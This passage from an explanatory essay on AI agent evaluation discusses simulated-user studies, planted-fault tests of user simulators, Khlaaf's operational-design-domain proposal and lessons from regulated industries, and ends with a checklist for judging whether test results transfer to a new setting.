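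The study also shows less about real customers than the 0.94 suggests, because both rankings come from the same simulated conversations. The comparison tests the grader, not whether the simulated customers behave like real ones. Replacing the customer model with one from another company barely changed the result, but both models could be too polite. *SimulatorArena* (2025) has more direct evidence, from 909 conversations in which real people worked with an assistant on maths or a document. Ratings from the best simulated users correlated at 0.7 with those people's ratings, which is enough to tell strong assistants from weak ones but probably not to separate two strong ones.

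The studies also differ on what counts as success. Bodhwani and colleagues, who use the database to decide whether a task succeeded, had three people rate 150 conversations. Of the conversations rated satisfactory, 57.5 percent had failed, compared with 57.3 percent of the whole sample, so a satisfactory rating gave no information about success. Zhou, Sun and colleagues found that the people playing customers judged 70.6 percent of the officially failed conversations successful. They attribute this largely to a fault in the check, which doesn't count correct refusals or different but valid solutions as successes. Both can be right, because a customer can't see that a refund never reached the database, and an automated check doesn't measure whether she was happy with an exchange instead. A tester should therefore report both the person's judgement and the result of the check, as with legality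 and acceptability on the road.

In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026) tested whether existing checks would detect bad simulated users. They planted ten faults, such as pursuing the wrong goal, approving broken work or favouring one agent. Three existing sets of checks caught six, five and six of the faults. None caught the favouritism, which directly distorts a ranking of agents, and their combined scores were higher for users who approved broken work than for normal ones.

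The researchers' checks caught all ten planted faults, but the researchers had designed both the faults and the checks. A fault also counted as caught if any one of many measures reacted to it. When only half of the simulated users approved broken work, the researchers' measures of overall user behaviour did no better than chance at spotting the affected groups. Still, testers of simulated traffic could usefully plant faults too, for example by removing every red-light runner and checking whether the realism score falls.

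The practical compromise in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap* is to use simulated users for broad comparisons of agents, then have people repeat a smaller set of tasks, both easy and hard, and report whether the ranking holds. If two agents perform similarly, the test with people still has to be large, because distinguishing a 64 percent success rate from a 60 percent one with reasonable confidence takes more than 2,000 conversations with each agent.

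### An operational design domain for general AI

A customer-service agent has a fairly clear job, but the model inside it can also write software or discuss a medical diagnosis. In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, Khlaaf (2023) argues that nobody can assess the safety of such a model in general, because it has too many possible uses. She proposes borrowing the operational design domain (ODD) from automated driving. A developer would describe the application, the people involved, the points at which harm could enter or spread, the protected characteristics of those affected, such as age or disability, and the assets at stake, then assess the risks separately for each intended use.

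She compares this with aviation, where authorities certify a particular aircraft design, not a generic vehicle. The evidence from simulated customers supports her. Even within one shop's 18 tasks, the agent's success rate depended on the customer's dialect, so a single score for "customer service" would be too broad. *Generalizability of Large Language Model-Based Agents* (2025) similarly argues that researchers who claim an agent generalises should state the domain and type of task the claim covers. It notes that two studies of household agents used quite different definitions.

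Khlaaf puts the likelihood of each harm, which is the hardest number to estimate, outside the scope of her proposal. Without these likelihoods, a tester can list risks but can't add them up as in the residual-risk sum.

An operational design domain (ODD) suits some agents better than others. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026) distinguishes domain-specific agents, which have a fixed range of tasks and only the tools for them, from general-purpose ones such as Claude Code, which can edit files, run commands and use the internet. Users decide what a general-purpose agent is for and keep finding new uses, so an ODD that listed the intended applications would soon be out of date. An agent also may not recognise that a request has taken it outside its domain, whereas a self-driving car can detect rain and pull over.

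This is a serious objection to listing tasks, but a developer can limit what an agent can do even when nobody can list what people will ask. For example, a tester can check that an agent can read a company's files but can't delete them, spend money or write to outsiders. The tester can also send requests from outside the stated domain and count how often the agent declines or hands over to a person. But permissions don't cover unwritten norms. An agent allowed to email the whole company can still send something that any new employee would know to keep private, much as the models in NormAct overlooked norms they knew.

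Microsoft's *Learning from other domains to advance AI evaluation and testing* summarises case studies by outside experts on eight fields that have faced versions of this problem, including aviation, medicines, nuclear energy and bank stress tests. All eight fields traded safety against aims such as efficiency and innovation, and their early choices about testing were hard to undo. Strict testing before release, as in aviation, gives strong assurance but is expensive and slow to adapt. Where the tested system and its surroundings keep affecting each other, as in cybersecurity and banking, authorities use tests more to learn about risks than to trigger enforcement.

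The closest parallels to general AI were genome editing and nanoscience, where the experts found it difficult to set risk thresholds in the abstract but easier to assess risks for a particular use. This agrees with Khlaaf, although Microsoft sells general-purpose AI and would benefit if much of the assessment fell to the customers who apply it. The company does say that testers should examine both models and complete systems. That seems right, because a fault in a shared model can affect every application that uses it at once.

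### Where the premises of a driving test hold

Tests of autonomous driving are informative because driving has a bounded domain, countable harm, known exposure, written law and recorded behaviour. The ratings below are judgements, and a particular product may do better or worse.

| Premise | Robotaxi in a new city | Robot on pavements or indoors | Customer-service agent | General-purpose agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
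| Bounded domain | Yes | Yes | Mostly | No, only its permissions |
| Countable harm | Yes | Injuries yes, discomfort no | Wrong transactions yes, bad advice partly | Partly |
| Known exposure | After a local count | Rarely | Yes, from the company's records | No |
| Written law | Yes, but it may differ | Hardly any | Company policy and consumer law | Depends on the task |
| Recorded behaviour | Partly | Partly | Yes | The agent's actions, but rarely people's reactions |

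For testing purposes, the customer-service agent is more like the car than the pavement robot is. A company already has a written policy and records of what its customers ask for and how often, so it could estimate a failure rate by drawing tasks at random from those records, as testers do with traffic. The main danger is that the records show how customers treated human staff, and customers may treat software differently once they learn which requests it accepts.

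The biggest gap for the pavement robot is in exposure data, because hardly anyone counts how often people in a particular mall stop suddenly or walk in groups. For general-purpose agents, a driving-style failure rate would mean little because so many of its premises don't hold. Testers can still use parts of the method, such as planting faults, varying the people, and scoring task performance and compliance with the norm together.

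### A checklist for a transfer claim

1. Decide whether the claim is about a score, a ranking or only a method. If it is about a ranking, ask how far apart the systems were in the original test.
2. Find out whether the system is still the same one. Retraining, new tools or a new remote-support team all weaken the old evidence.
3. Write down why the system passed, and check that the reason also applies in the new setting.
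4. List the kinds of encounter that occur in the new setting but not in the test. Test them, keep the system away from them, or work out how often it could fail in them before the claim collapses.
5. Replace the old exposures with local counts and see whether the score or the ranking changes.
6. Repeat a sample of the tests with real people from the new setting, and report the results for each group separately.
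7. Ask how people there show disapproval, and check that the logs would record it.
8. Before launch, write down which results in the first months would show that the claim was wrong, and who will stop the service if they appear.
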